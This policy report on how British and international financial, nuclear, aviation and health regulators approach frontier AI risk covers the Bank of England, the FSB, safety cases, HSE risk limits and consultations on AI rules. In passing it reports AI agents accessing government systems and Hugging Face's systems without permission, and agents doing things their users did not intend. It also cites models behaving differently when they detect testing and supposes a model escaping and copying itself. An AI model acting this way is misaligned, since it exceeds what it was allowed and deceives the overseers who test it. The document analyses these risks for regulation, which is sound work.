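Criminals may also soon have access to comparable models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, often after removing its safeguards. The FPC cited evidence that such models might be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Restricting access to a model like Mythos may therefore give banks less than a year to prepare.

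### Bailey's letters

On 9 July Bailey (2026) wrote to Meg Hillier, the Treasury Committee's chair, that firms should not treat frontier AI as a "minor extension of the existing cyber threat". He accepted that early uses of the models seemed mainly positive and that some limits on access were necessary. At a hearing soon afterwards, MPs asked whether risks to financial stability had increased. Bailey called the answer "an unambiguous yes", pointing to the conflict in the Middle East and frontier AI's consequences for cyber risk, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

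Two weeks later the Daily Mail called the Bank's own cyber defences unsophisticated. Bailey denied this in his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026), and added that the Bank wanted stronger international coordination on testing frontier models "before wider deployment". This request differed from the May statement's instruction to banks to prepare for whatever the labs released.

On 31 August he took the argument to the finance ministers and central bankers of the G20, the group of large economies, writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. He described models with growing autonomy and "threat capabilities", and warned that the risks would cross borders (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He also urged countries to strengthen their cybersecurity (Vasques, 2026, *New AI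 models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). He wanted countries to coordinate the safe release of new models, according to *Bank of England chief warns AI cyber risk threatens financial stability*, in the trade magazine Insurance Business.

### The article of 30 September

Bailey made his broadest argument in an article on the Bank's website on 30 September, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had accessed some Australian government systems without permission. Ingham's *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (2026) quotes the article at length.

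He first claimed that the most advanced models are improving themselves through what he called "recursive learning". Unless people have an effective way to intervene, he wrote, the process is like a closed loop, and the model "progressively governs itself". If such a model were powerful enough, society could find it harder to oversee it and step in. He thought the question had become urgent because it matters more as systems become more capable.

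Frontier AI increases the scale and sophistication of cyberattacks, so Bailey argued that central banks could no longer consider the resilience of banks and payment networks "separately from advances in artificial intelligence". They also could not assume that technical progress alone would solve the problem. He thought AI's potential benefits were "immense" and saw the challenge as making sure that society could still govern these systems as they became more capable.

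Bailey proposed starting with "rigorous model testing", both before and after deployment, so that intervention would be possible and effective. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) quotes his argument that tests would help people understand how complex systems behave, find their weaknesses and establish whether safeguards deserve confidence. He wanted an agreed way for regulators and policymakers to test self-improving models and intervene in them. More formal rules might emerge over time, he wrote, but were not the right place to start.

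Bailey's first premise went further than the FPC had in July. The FPC had found evidence that AI was speeding up parts of AI research, but called fully autonomous self-improvement "unproven". The evidence for Bailey's premise has since grown stronger, and in November Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its own threshold for automated research. However, people still direct much of the work at the labs, so self-improvement is not yet fully autonomous.

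His preference for testing first is reasonable as long as nobody knows what a rule should require. The labs have rewritten their own thresholds several times since 2023, and a law based on an early version might by now require the wrong tests. But somebody needs the authority to act on a bad result, and AISI lacks it. If Bailey is right that society may be losing its ability to intervene, voluntary tests are a modest remedy. Ministers oppose compulsory testing before release, so Britain will have only voluntary tests for now.

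Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had been more open to new rules. According to the trade publication Hedgeweek, she suggested that AI agents could require dedicated regulation because continuous human supervision may become hard to maintain. The Bank has also explored "kill switches" that would halt AI trading in a crisis (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). These would provide the power to intervene that Bailey was asking for, though only within financial markets.

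### What regulators can ask of suppliers

The critical third party regime gives British financial regulators their most direct authority over technology companies. Parliament created the powers in 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' recommendation, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee them.

The first UK designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They covered the relevant Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle companies, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The Treasury designated five more suppliers on 17 November. EU regulators named 19 critical technology providers in November 2025, under a law that lets them supervise such companies directly, as Reuters reported in *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers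 for finance industry* (2025). The British list will probably remain short, because the Treasury has said it intends to designate only a small number of providers, according to the law firm HSF Kramer in *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

The FCA explains in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* that oversight of designated suppliers covers only the resilience of the services they provide to UK financial firms. Designation does not make a supplier a regulated financial firm. Several of the designated cloud companies also sell access to frontier models. If a cloud failure cut off a bank's access to a model, the regulators could ask the cloud company what went wrong and how it would prevent a repeat.

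But a faulty update that made a model misread loan applications might not count as a resilience failure, which would leave the bank relying on its contract with the lab to get an explanation. Designating the lab itself would help with outages and security breaches, and perhaps with badly managed updates, but it would not give the FCA a general power to decide whether a model was safe to release.

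The FPC acknowledged in November that the regime would "only partially address some risks" from frontier AI. From 18 March 2027, firms must report their important suppliers in a common format, which will at least tell regulators more about who depends on whom and should help them find real cases like the ten banks with one supplier. Many companies that serve several banks will still be too small to designate, and in the FPC's middle scenario these are among the most likely places for trouble to spread.

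### Autonomous agents enter the record

In July the FPC had been worried mainly about people using AI to attack banks. By its 19 November meeting, it was also worried about AI agents that banks and their customers had chosen to use. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) says recent incidents had shown that agents are more likely to do something their developers and users did not intend as they take on harder tasks. The FPC called this misalignment, as the labs do. It wanted firms to restrict what agents can access and to monitor what they do. It also judged that rigorous testing of models, by AISI among others, was important for using them safely. This was close to what Bailey had asked for in September, and a statutory committee now backed it.

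The FPC thought that agents could also threaten stability while doing exactly what their users want. Suppose millions of savers tell their agents to keep their money somewhere safe. A rumour spreads about a bank, and every agent moves its owner's savings within minutes. Each agent has followed its instructions sensibly, but together they have caused a bank run. In an ordinary run, the authorities have a chance to respond because people need time to hear the rumour and act on it, but agents could remove much of that time.

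If an agent makes a payment to the wrong person, the bank needs to know which agent acted, for whom and with what permission. The FPC wanted quick answers on who is liable and how customers get their money back. Some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. Agents still appeared to play little part in the most important financial functions, so these concerns were mostly about the near future.

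The Bank has meanwhile built up its own knowledge of the models. In July it set up a forum where major financial firms with access to frontier models share what they learn with the authorities. On the day of the November meeting, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA proposed more detailed expectations for how firms should manage cyber risk. The Bank also plans a Systemic Resilience Council to coordinate action with senior industry figures. The FPC wants the system to contain disruption, continue its critical services and recover. It does not expect these measures to prevent every failure.

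### The Financial Stability Board and the United States

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI responsibly, in an effort to give the world's financial firms a common approach. The practices cover how a firm governs AI across the organisation and how it manages each system from development to use. The FSB wrote them for boards and senior managers, and added case studies from firms. Bailey told Hillier in July that one practice deals with cyber risk and includes early lessons from frontier AI.

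The FSB took comments on the June draft until 22 July. Its questions included whether the draft struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents. The FSB calls the practices a menu and cannot make firms adopt them, so national regulators would have to turn them into requirements. The practices cover how banks use AI, so they would do little to meet Bailey's August request for coordination over what the labs release.

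American financial regulators have comparable consumer powers and an older way to oversee some suppliers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal bank regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, without a finance ministry having to designate them first. But Congress had bookkeeping and similar work in mind, and it is much less clear how far the Act would apply to a lab whose model a bank uses.

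The US differs more from Britain in who worries about the models themselves. Trump's June executive order assigned the NSA to judge a model's hacking ability in a classified process. In Britain, Bailey and the FPC have argued publicly for model testing and published the scenarios behind their concern. But the US Treasury shares the concern about cyberattacks on finance. It co-leads the G7's Cyber Expert Group with the Bank, and Bailey told Hillier that the group would speed up and expand its work on AI.

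### How much of the labs' concern fits a financial mandate

Financial regulators' concerns about AI have moved closer to those of the frontier labs. Three years ago, regulators asked whether a bank's model was fair and accurate. They now ask whether models can break into networks, whether agents obey their users, and whether anyone tests a model before its release.

The FPC still selects from the labs' concerns according to its legal duty to protect the financial system. The frontier AI chapter of its July report omits biological weapons, although all three labs list them. It mentions self-improvement mainly as a reason cyber risk might grow faster than expected. If a model escaped a lab's control and copied itself onto a university's computers, the labs would regard that as one of the most serious possible events. The FPC would have reason to act only if the escape threatened banks, markets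 or the infrastructure they depend on.

The regulators also worry about risks for which no lab has a threshold, such as a bank run caused by obedient AI agents or outages caused by too many software fixes. The regulators' concerns and the labs' thresholds overlap most on hacking. Even there, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no separate threshold for the ability that alarmed regulators in Mythos, the model that did more than any other to change their minds.

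Bailey's September article is the best evidence for a deeper convergence, because in it he asks whether society can still govern AI, a question much wider than finance. But the article gave the Bank no new powers. The Bank's requirements still apply mostly to banks and their suppliers, and they rest on the assumption that systems will sometimes fail and that firms can then restore them. This works for a payment outage, since a bank with good backups can rebuild its records, but it offers little protection against the irreversible harms that most worry the labs.

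## Safety targets and safety cases in nuclear power, aviation and workplaces

Nobody can undo a radioactive release or a plane crash, so regulators of nuclear power and aviation try to decide in advance how much risk people should have to tolerate. They then require the operator to show that its plant or product stays below that level. In these industries, "safe" means that the risk is within a stated limit and that someone has a duty to demonstrate this.

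Just before the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) called "AI safety" a contested term and the summit's focus on extreme risks too narrow. It argued that if AI was going to matter as much as the organisers expected, governments should treat it like medicines, food, transport or energy, where regulators check that products work as intended, that their harms are proportionate and that the public can trust them. It added that many AI risks come from how a particular system works in use and have little to do with the underlying model's capabilities. This describes most domain harms better than the risk of a model helping someone make a pathogen. Nuclear power and aviation are useful comparisons because their regulators deal with very rare disasters as well as everyday injuries.

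### How much risk is tolerable

HSE, Britain's workplace regulator, divides risks into three regions. It regards a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. Below a lower limit, a risk is "broadly acceptable" and HSE rarely asks for further precautions. A risk between the limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth.

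The main figures come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) and a 1992 HSE document on nuclear power stations, which ONR keeps on its website.

| What could happen | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public exposed to an industrial risk | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of either | Broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million a year |
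| One accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Large radioactive release from one reactor | Design objective of no more than 1 in 10 million a year |

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks people already tolerated. In 1992, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily faced, though fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, faced more. HSE made the public limit ten times stricter because workers, unlike people who live near a plant, know about the risk and have some choice. The public limit was about the same as the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

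HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the actual risk was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 390,000 for people in service jobs, so most risk reduction comes from the ALARP duty. HSE has also acted on a risk below the broadly acceptable level. Domestic gas was killing about one person in 1.5 million a year, but HSE took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

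The figure for accidents killing 50 or more people comes from a political judgement. HSE studied the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and the operators made improvements. Parliament discussed the results, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE later turned that judgement into a general criterion for major industrial sites.

### One in a billion flight hours

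The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its limit for each kind of aircraft system failure on how bad the result would be. Under its guidance for large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, a failure that could kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers should happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure, meaning two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, is about once in a billion flight hours. That threshold for deaths is far lower than the thousands of victims in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

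According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, engineers set a limit of one in a billion flight hours for each failure that could cause a fatal accident. Faulty aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the engineers wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 such possible failures and divided the target equally among them. If all the aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours over their lifetimes, a failure exactly at this limit has about a 10% chance of occurring.

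Besides meeting the numerical target, an aircraft design must ensure that no single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA uses calculations to supplement engineering judgement. It does not expect manufacturers to calculate the probability of mistakes by pilots or maintenance crews, which it considers infeasible.

### Building a safety case and getting it accepted

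British operators usually show that they have met their duty with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the safety case was formally introduced to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers list a system's hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, remove those they can and reduce the rest. Someone responsible for the system must then accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it further.

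Engineers structure a safety case as an argument. A broad claim, such as that a reactor is safe to operate, rests on narrower claims about cooling, shutdown and containment. Each narrower claim needs evidence and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. The operator starts the case during design and keeps it up to date until the plant closes.

HSE's 1992 document gives a simplified example of the calculations. Suppose the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down automatically, but the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 times it is needed. The chance of both failures in a given year is 1/100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 million. As with the ten banks, multiplying the figures is only valid if the failures are independent, so engineers have to search for shared causes.

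A regulator then examines the case and can reject it. An oil company may not operate a platform in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case. HSE gives its assessors criteria for checking whether the company has estimated the danger to workers properly. ONR can withhold the permissions a nuclear site needs for major steps, and the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. At a frontier lab, the company's own leadership decides whether its safety argument is good enough.

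### Drawing the same line for AI

One way to extend HSE's criterion to larger disasters is to keep frequency times deaths constant. Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years is an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The same average allows an accident that kills 5,000 people, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, once in 500,000 years.

The labs' thresholds mostly specify how severe a harm must be, but not what likelihood of it is acceptable. OpenAI, for example, states how many deaths count as severe harm but not what likelihood of causing them it would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that wording a score of 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance.

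California's and New York's frontier AI laws also leave out frequency. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises the laws' definition of catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. HSE uses almost the same number of people but also specifies a frequency, "once in 5,000 years".

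Because it leaves out probability, a capability threshold specifies when a lab has to add safeguards but not how reliable they have to be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the related argument that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

Labs also often judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds to a baseline such as the risk from competitors' models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that this baseline can keep moving, so the total risk may keep growing even if each company adds only a little to what its rivals have already released. HSE's upper limits, by contrast, do not rise when a neighbouring factory is dangerous.

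The figure of 500,000 years is only an illustration. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. The figure also assumes that a disaster with a hundred times more deaths should be a hundred times rarer. If society wanted it to be ten thousand times rarer, the limit for 5,000 deaths would be one in 50 million years. HSE's criterion also covers one site, whereas people use a frontier model all over the world. If ten labs each met the 500,000-year limit exactly, the combined risk would be about one such disaster in 50,000 years.

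A bigger problem is that many of the harms labs worry about are deliberate. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the outside events that engineers must consider, and a chemical plant's pumps fail by accident. Criminals, however, look for ways past a model's safeguards and can share what they find. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if they failed independently, but an attacker may find a single trick that defeats both.

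Anterola and colleagues tried to supply the missing numbers. They multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does, then subtract the damage that would have happened without AI. For example, if 2% of 1,000 attacks a year succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, the total is $20 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 3%, it adds $10 million.

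For hacking by a model like Claude Mythos Preview, they estimated that a lab would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves and presented the result as a first attempt. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to justify any number.

### What AI developers borrowed

AI developers have adopted some of this tradition's language. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safety cases to their frameworks, and AISI made them a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since sketched one safety case arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks and another that relies on controls around the model.

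Feakins and colleagues argue that these AI safety cases depart from established practice in ways that weaken them. Their main objection is that developers tend to write the case around the decision to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers test their designs too, but they also have to justify decisions made throughout development. An AI developer working this way would explain, for instance, what it did about dangerous biological information in the training data before it trained the model.

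They also criticise how developers choose hazards. One influential proposal counts only harms involving thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But a model that pursues the wrong goal has the same fault whether it flatters a user or sabotages a power grid. A safety engineer would record the fault as a hazard, then estimate the damage it could do. They found weak arguments too, including a claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, which came with evidence but no explanation of how the evidence supported it.

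The three researchers work at the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases, and Habli also co-wrote the paper on upstream and downstream safety. They have a professional interest in the older methods, but one incident supports their point about timing. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems had not been released, so a safety case prepared only for release would have come too late.

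Developers can reply that nobody has failure data for abilities that have only just appeared. This argument came up before the York paper, in a discussion with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants thought frontier models too new, too changeable and too general for precise probabilities. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

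The history supports both sides. The designers of Britain's first nuclear power stations could not calculate the risk of plant failure, so they used very robust equipment and several layers of protection. Better estimates came later, partly from data on similar equipment in other industries. AI developers have less data of this kind to use, and a new model may have abilities its predecessor lacked.

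But the lack of data is mainly a reason not to demand precise probabilities. Feakins and colleagues don't insist on them; they accept qualitative arguments and expect many numerical methods to work poorly for AI. A lab doesn't need failure statistics to start its safety case earlier, list smaller hazards or explain how its evidence supports its claims.

More paperwork would not guarantee more safety. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. One protection is an outside regulator that can reject the case.

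### What the regulators now say about AI

The most detailed recent account is *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR's report on the two AI trials it ran with HSE, the Environment Agency and nuclear companies. Both trials used AI to interpret images. ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing rules, under which operators must achieve set outcomes but can choose how. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and separate inspectors would assess any real application.

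ONR expects operators to compare an AI system with the alternatives over the plant's whole life and to protect against its failure. Since operators stay accountable for AI they buy, they need staff who understand how the system can fail. ONR also found that a system trained for one task, such as finding defects in X-ray images of metal parts, is easier to check than a generative model with many uses. But because manufacturing standards are high, there are few defects to train such a system on.

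ONR-commissioned research found no suitable way yet to assure an AI system whose failure would have serious consequences, although operators could use AI in many places alongside conventional technology. ONR itself now sees signs that good system design could make an adequate safety case possible for some applications. A route map prepared for ONR (2026) ranks the risk of using AI by how independently a system acts and what would happen if it failed.

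The British government is meanwhile reconsidering how regulators use the risk limits. In March 2026, its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) statement promised an independent expert panel on how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability framework. The government wants more proportionate decisions without reducing protection for workers or the public. It is also giving ONR a legal objective to support growth, climate and national security goals. These changes could affect how much an operator has to spend to get well below the limits, even if the limits stay the same.

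HSE has no separate risk limit for AI, which comes under the same general duty as other workplace hazards.

Aviation regulators are also extending existing methods. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. The European Union's aviation safety agency has developed its AI guidance in stages, beginning with AI that assists people or works alongside them. For complex aircraft software in general, the FAA accepts that nobody can test every state, so it asks for stricter checks during development when a failure would do more harm. A manufacturer also needs approval for major changes to a certified design, so a lab could not update a model in a cockpit as freely as it updates a chatbot.

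## Consultation responses and the learned societies

Regulators usually ask outsiders for their views before changing their rules on AI. Officials choose the questions, and anyone interested can answer. Staff or contractors then summarize hundreds of responses for decision makers, who may or may not follow the summary. A harm can drop out of the definition of safety at any of these stages. Few people will raise a danger the questions don't mention, and a summary can't include evidence from a company that never replied. Learned societies depend heavily on this process because they can only advise.

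### What the MHRA asked about health

In December 2025 the MHRA invited evidence for the National Commission on AI in healthcare, with responses due by 2 February 2026. Its *Call for Evidence* (2025) asked whether the rules for health products needed changing, whether they were sufficient in five areas (including transparency and clinical evidence), how to monitor products after sale, and who should be liable when something goes wrong.

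Some questions limited what respondents could say. One asked them to rate the current rules on a scale from "too restrictive [stifles innovation]" to "too loose [risks patient safety]". A doctor who thought the rules both overloaded small companies with paperwork and missed dangerous software updates could not record both complaints on this scale. Another question asked how to give the NHS "fast access to safe and effective AI health technology", which assumes that faster access is desirable.

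The liability question came with two scenarios, one in which a clinician wrongly overrides a correct AI tool and one in which a clinician wrongly follows a mistaken one. Both focus on the clinician's decision, and neither includes a frontier lab whose update caused the mistake, though respondents were free to bring it up.

No question was about catastrophic risk. The closest was a prompt, under the question about monitoring products after sale, that invited comments of up to 500 words on foundation models and "highly capable agentic AI". The omission is reasonable, since the MHRA regulates medical products and could do little with an opinion about engineered pathogens. But it means the responses are not evidence that patients or doctors consider catastrophic risk unimportant.

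### Patients, clinicians and industry

The MHRA received 761 responses, of which 511 came from individuals and 238 from organisations, while the other 12 respondents did not say (MHRA, 2026). MHRA's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare* explains that the agency had produced digital posters for healthcare settings. People already in contact with health services were therefore probably more likely to hear about the consultation.

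The list of organisations includes seven medical royal colleges, the Royal College of Nursing, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on it, although organisations could ask the MHRA not to name them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health while the call was open.

HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* includes the most widely reported result, that 73% of respondents thought the rules were insufficient. This figure applies only to safety and performance standards. The main groups of respondents differed more on other questions.

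| | Patients and public | Healthcare professionals | Healthcare providers | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common view of the current rules | Too loose (77%) | Too loose (52%) | Too restrictive (48%) | Too restrictive (65%) |
| Transparency rules are insufficient | 83% | 66% | 64% | 54% |
| Most common view of liability law | Unfit for AI (75%) | Unfit for AI (50%) | Unfit for AI (49%) | Has gaps but mostly works (62%) |

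("Too loose" and "too restrictive" include the milder answers "somewhat loose" and "somewhat restrictive".)

Patients and industry also disagreed about the rules on data. Among patients and the public, 82% thought them insufficient, while industry respondents were more likely to think them sufficient (48%) than insufficient (37%). Each group was most critical where it had most to lose, since patients worry about companies using their records and companies pay for compliance. But more than half of industry respondents also found the rules on transparency, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale insufficient. This is fairly strong evidence of a real problem, because stricter rules in those areas would cost many of them money.

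When groups disagree this much, the overall percentage depends on how many people from each group respond. In industry, 65% of respondents called the rules too restrictive, so at most 35% can have called them too loose. If 300 patients and 100 people from industry responded to a call and answered as these groups did, at most 67% of all respondents would say "too loose". With 100 patients and 300 people from industry, the maximum would be 46%, even with the same split of opinion within each group.

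The trade publication HTN reported that 34% of respondents wanted significant reform and 35% a complete overhaul, but those figures covered only patients and the public. Among all respondents, 50% wanted substantial revision and 21% an overhaul, according to Medical Device Network. The difference matters to a minister deciding whether to amend the 2002 regulations or replace them.

Surveys with representative samples provide a partial check on self-selection. A UK government report on the Commission's research describes a December 2025 survey of 2,214 adults, whom the polling company Ipsos had recruited at random by address. They ranked patient safety, accountability and explainability above innovation, speed and economic benefit, so the preference for safety over speed extends beyond the people who chose to answer the MHRA. But the survey didn't repeat the MHRA's questions, so it can't show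 whether 77% of the whole population would call the rules too loose. Many people would probably have no opinion; more than a quarter of those surveyed did not know where the NHS used AI.

### How 761 answers became recommendations

A contractor, SurveyOptic, helped the MHRA run the call and analyse the results. The agency published percentages for the multiple-choice questions, but its summary of the written answers mostly uses words such as "some" and "many". It printed short quotations and a list of organisations but did not publish the full responses. A reader could not tell, for example, whether three people or 60 had described an injury caused by a general chatbot.

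Some respondents published their answers. The Faculty of Public Health, which sets professional standards for public health specialists, posted its response as *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in healthcare consultation*. The Faculty wanted significant reform and strongly disagreed that safety and performance standards were sufficient.

In addition to the call, the Commission held discussions with 117 people from 31 healthcare organisations and professional networks, who defined safety more broadly than the multiple-choice questions had. They worried that busy staff would trust AI too readily, that trainees would lose the chance to develop their own judgement, and that junior clinicians would be afraid to challenge a system their hospital had endorsed. They also treated biased training data as a danger to patients as well as a matter of fairness.

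A separate discussion with lawyers, medical defence unions and regulators, held at the Ada Lovelace Institute, came closest to addressing the role of frontier labs. Participants considered how far the developer of a general-purpose model should be responsible for harm caused by a product built on it. They thought that clinicians, and through them the NHS, might pay for most failures while companies further up the supply chain were protected. At an industry roundtable run by the trade association techUK, participants feared that doctors could become "liability sinks" for faults they could not prevent.

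The Health Foundation reviewed how researchers classify harm from AI in healthcare. Its team screened 267 records, included 16 studies and interviewed four experts. The harms ranged from misdiagnosis and privacy breaches to wasted resources and loss of trust. The reviewers also listed "misalignment with human values" among the risks specific to AI, along with invented answers. The frontier labs use "misalignment" for a possible route to catastrophe, whereas in this review it is one of many reasons a health product might treat people badly. The review found little real-world evidence about any of these harms, and no existing classification that would meet a regulator's needs.

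Several themes from the responses reappear in the Commission's final recommendations, notably continuous monitoring and a clearer division of responsibility. It is unclear whether the responses led the Commission to include them, since its chair and deputy chair wrote that the findings reinforced what they had already learned from their other work. The call may have mattered most as political support, because ministers could accept the recommendations knowing that patients, clinicians and companies all wanted reform.

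### Who answered the Financial Stability Board

The FSB consulted on its 12 sound practices between 10 June and 22 July 2026. Its seven questions asked whether its draft report on how financial firms adopt AI was clear, balanced and flexible, and whether the case studies were useful (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The labs' main concern is the risks of frontier models. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the practices to address these risks, although some might help.

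The list of respondents that the Financial Stability Board published in August has more than 120 names. Most are banks, insurers, payment companies, their trade associations, and small firms that sell AI or advice about it. No national academy is on the list, nor is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

That absence is weak evidence that the companies had nothing to say. Respondents could ask the FSB not to publish their answers, and trade bodies often speak for their members. techUK supported its response with examples of financial systems from Microsoft and Google Cloud. UK Finance's *Response to FSB Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is short because several of the banking association's members were replying directly or through international associations. The labs also had less reason to respond, because the FSB was asking about the conduct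 of their customers. Still, the public record contains no explanation from a named lab of what it could tell a bank about a model.

According to the Global Financial Markets Association's *Response to Consultation*, most of the large language models that financial firms use come from a few suppliers that do not share their training data, testing methods or validation data. A bank may lack the bargaining power to demand this information, and may find it hard to switch suppliers. The association wanted the Financial Stability Board to recognise dependence on a few suppliers as a risk to the whole financial system, which individual banks can't manage. The association represents large banks, which would benefit if regulators blamed them less for their suppliers' faults. Its description is still plausible, because most buyers of these models are in the same position.

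### Extreme scenarios and everyday harm

These responses disagreed most sharply over how much attention extreme events deserve. The Global Financial Markets Association warned against an "overemphasis on extreme tail-risk scenarios" in planning for cyberattacks. It argued that banks still needed to improve basic defences, such as controlling who can access a system and fixing known flaws. It said tools for recovering from an extreme AI-enabled attack were often not ready for a large bank, so money spent on them might buy less protection than money spent on the basics.

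This is a sensible way for one bank to spend its security budget. It is less convincing for the financial system, because a bank deciding how much to prepare for a system-wide failure doesn't bear most of the cost if one happens. Better Markets, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made that argument about several AI risks in its *Response to Consultation*. It said that practices addressed to individual firms cannot control a danger that arises only when many firms act alike. The Cyber Risk Institute's *Response to Consultation* likewise called for coordinated oversight of widely shared models.

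techUK took almost the opposite view to the Global Financial Markets Association. In techUK's *Response to Consultation*, it told the FSB that the exclusion of frontier AI "deserves more attention than a footnote". Labs were updating their models every few weeks, while guidance of this kind takes years to write and put into practice. It asked for a fixed date to review the guidance. It also reported that its members' purchasing teams described liability as "increasingly unplaceable" once a model developer, a cloud company, a software supplier and a bank were all involved.

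Better Markets considered consumer harm the central risk for decisions about households and small businesses. It described a student lender that paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle a case brought by the Massachusetts attorney general. The lender's AI model used the default rates of applicants' colleges as an input, which led to worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. Graduates of historically Black colleges could fare worse even with good credit. None of the labs' capability thresholds would identify this kind of harm, and a more capable model might find such patterns more efficiently.

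AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation* drew most directly on frontier safety research. It cited experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected that they were being tested, and argued that a bank therefore can't assume an AI agent will behave in use as it did in a trial. It recommended introducing agents gradually, with limits on transaction size and automatic cut-offs as the main protection. The labs worry about this behaviour because a model might conceal a catastrophic ability, but a bank can use the same research to stop an agent from sending money to the wrong place.

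AI Standards Lab also raised a problem that ordinary testing may miss. Language models tend to give less weight to information in the middle of long documents. A model might summarise a credit file fluently but leave out a broken loan condition on page 40, and nothing in the summary would alert the reader. The group suggested testing whether a model had used all the information it was given. It also objected to a draft practice under which boards would align their use of AI with their own appetite for risk, because a reckless board could comply, and it wanted regulatory limits to come first.

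Many respondents had something to gain. The Cyber Risk Institute asked the FSB to mention a risk framework linked to the institute's own cybersecurity standard. EthicAI, which sells independent assessments, emphasised the value of such assessments in its *Response to Consultation*. These interests help to explain why consultations produce so many requests for more assurance, standards and flexibility, though they don't make the arguments wrong. Better Markets complained that such exercises attract mainly the regulated industry and its suppliers, and asked the FSB to seek out consumer, labour and civil rights groups. The list of respondents largely supports the complaint, though it includes a few public-interest groups, such as Finance Watch.

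The FSB published its final guidance in October, and the headline of DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) shows that there were still 12 practices. The FSB's chair had already warned about frontier AI in August, nearly six weeks after the consultation closed, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). The FSB's definition of AI risk was therefore wider than its consultation suggested.

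### What MPs asked about finance

The Treasury Committee's inquiry began with broader questions about AI's risks to financial stability and to consumers, especially vulnerable ones, and how government and regulators should balance these risks against the benefits. Respondents could therefore discuss a biased loan decision and a market crash in the same submission. The committee received 84 submissions and letters from six AI and cloud providers.

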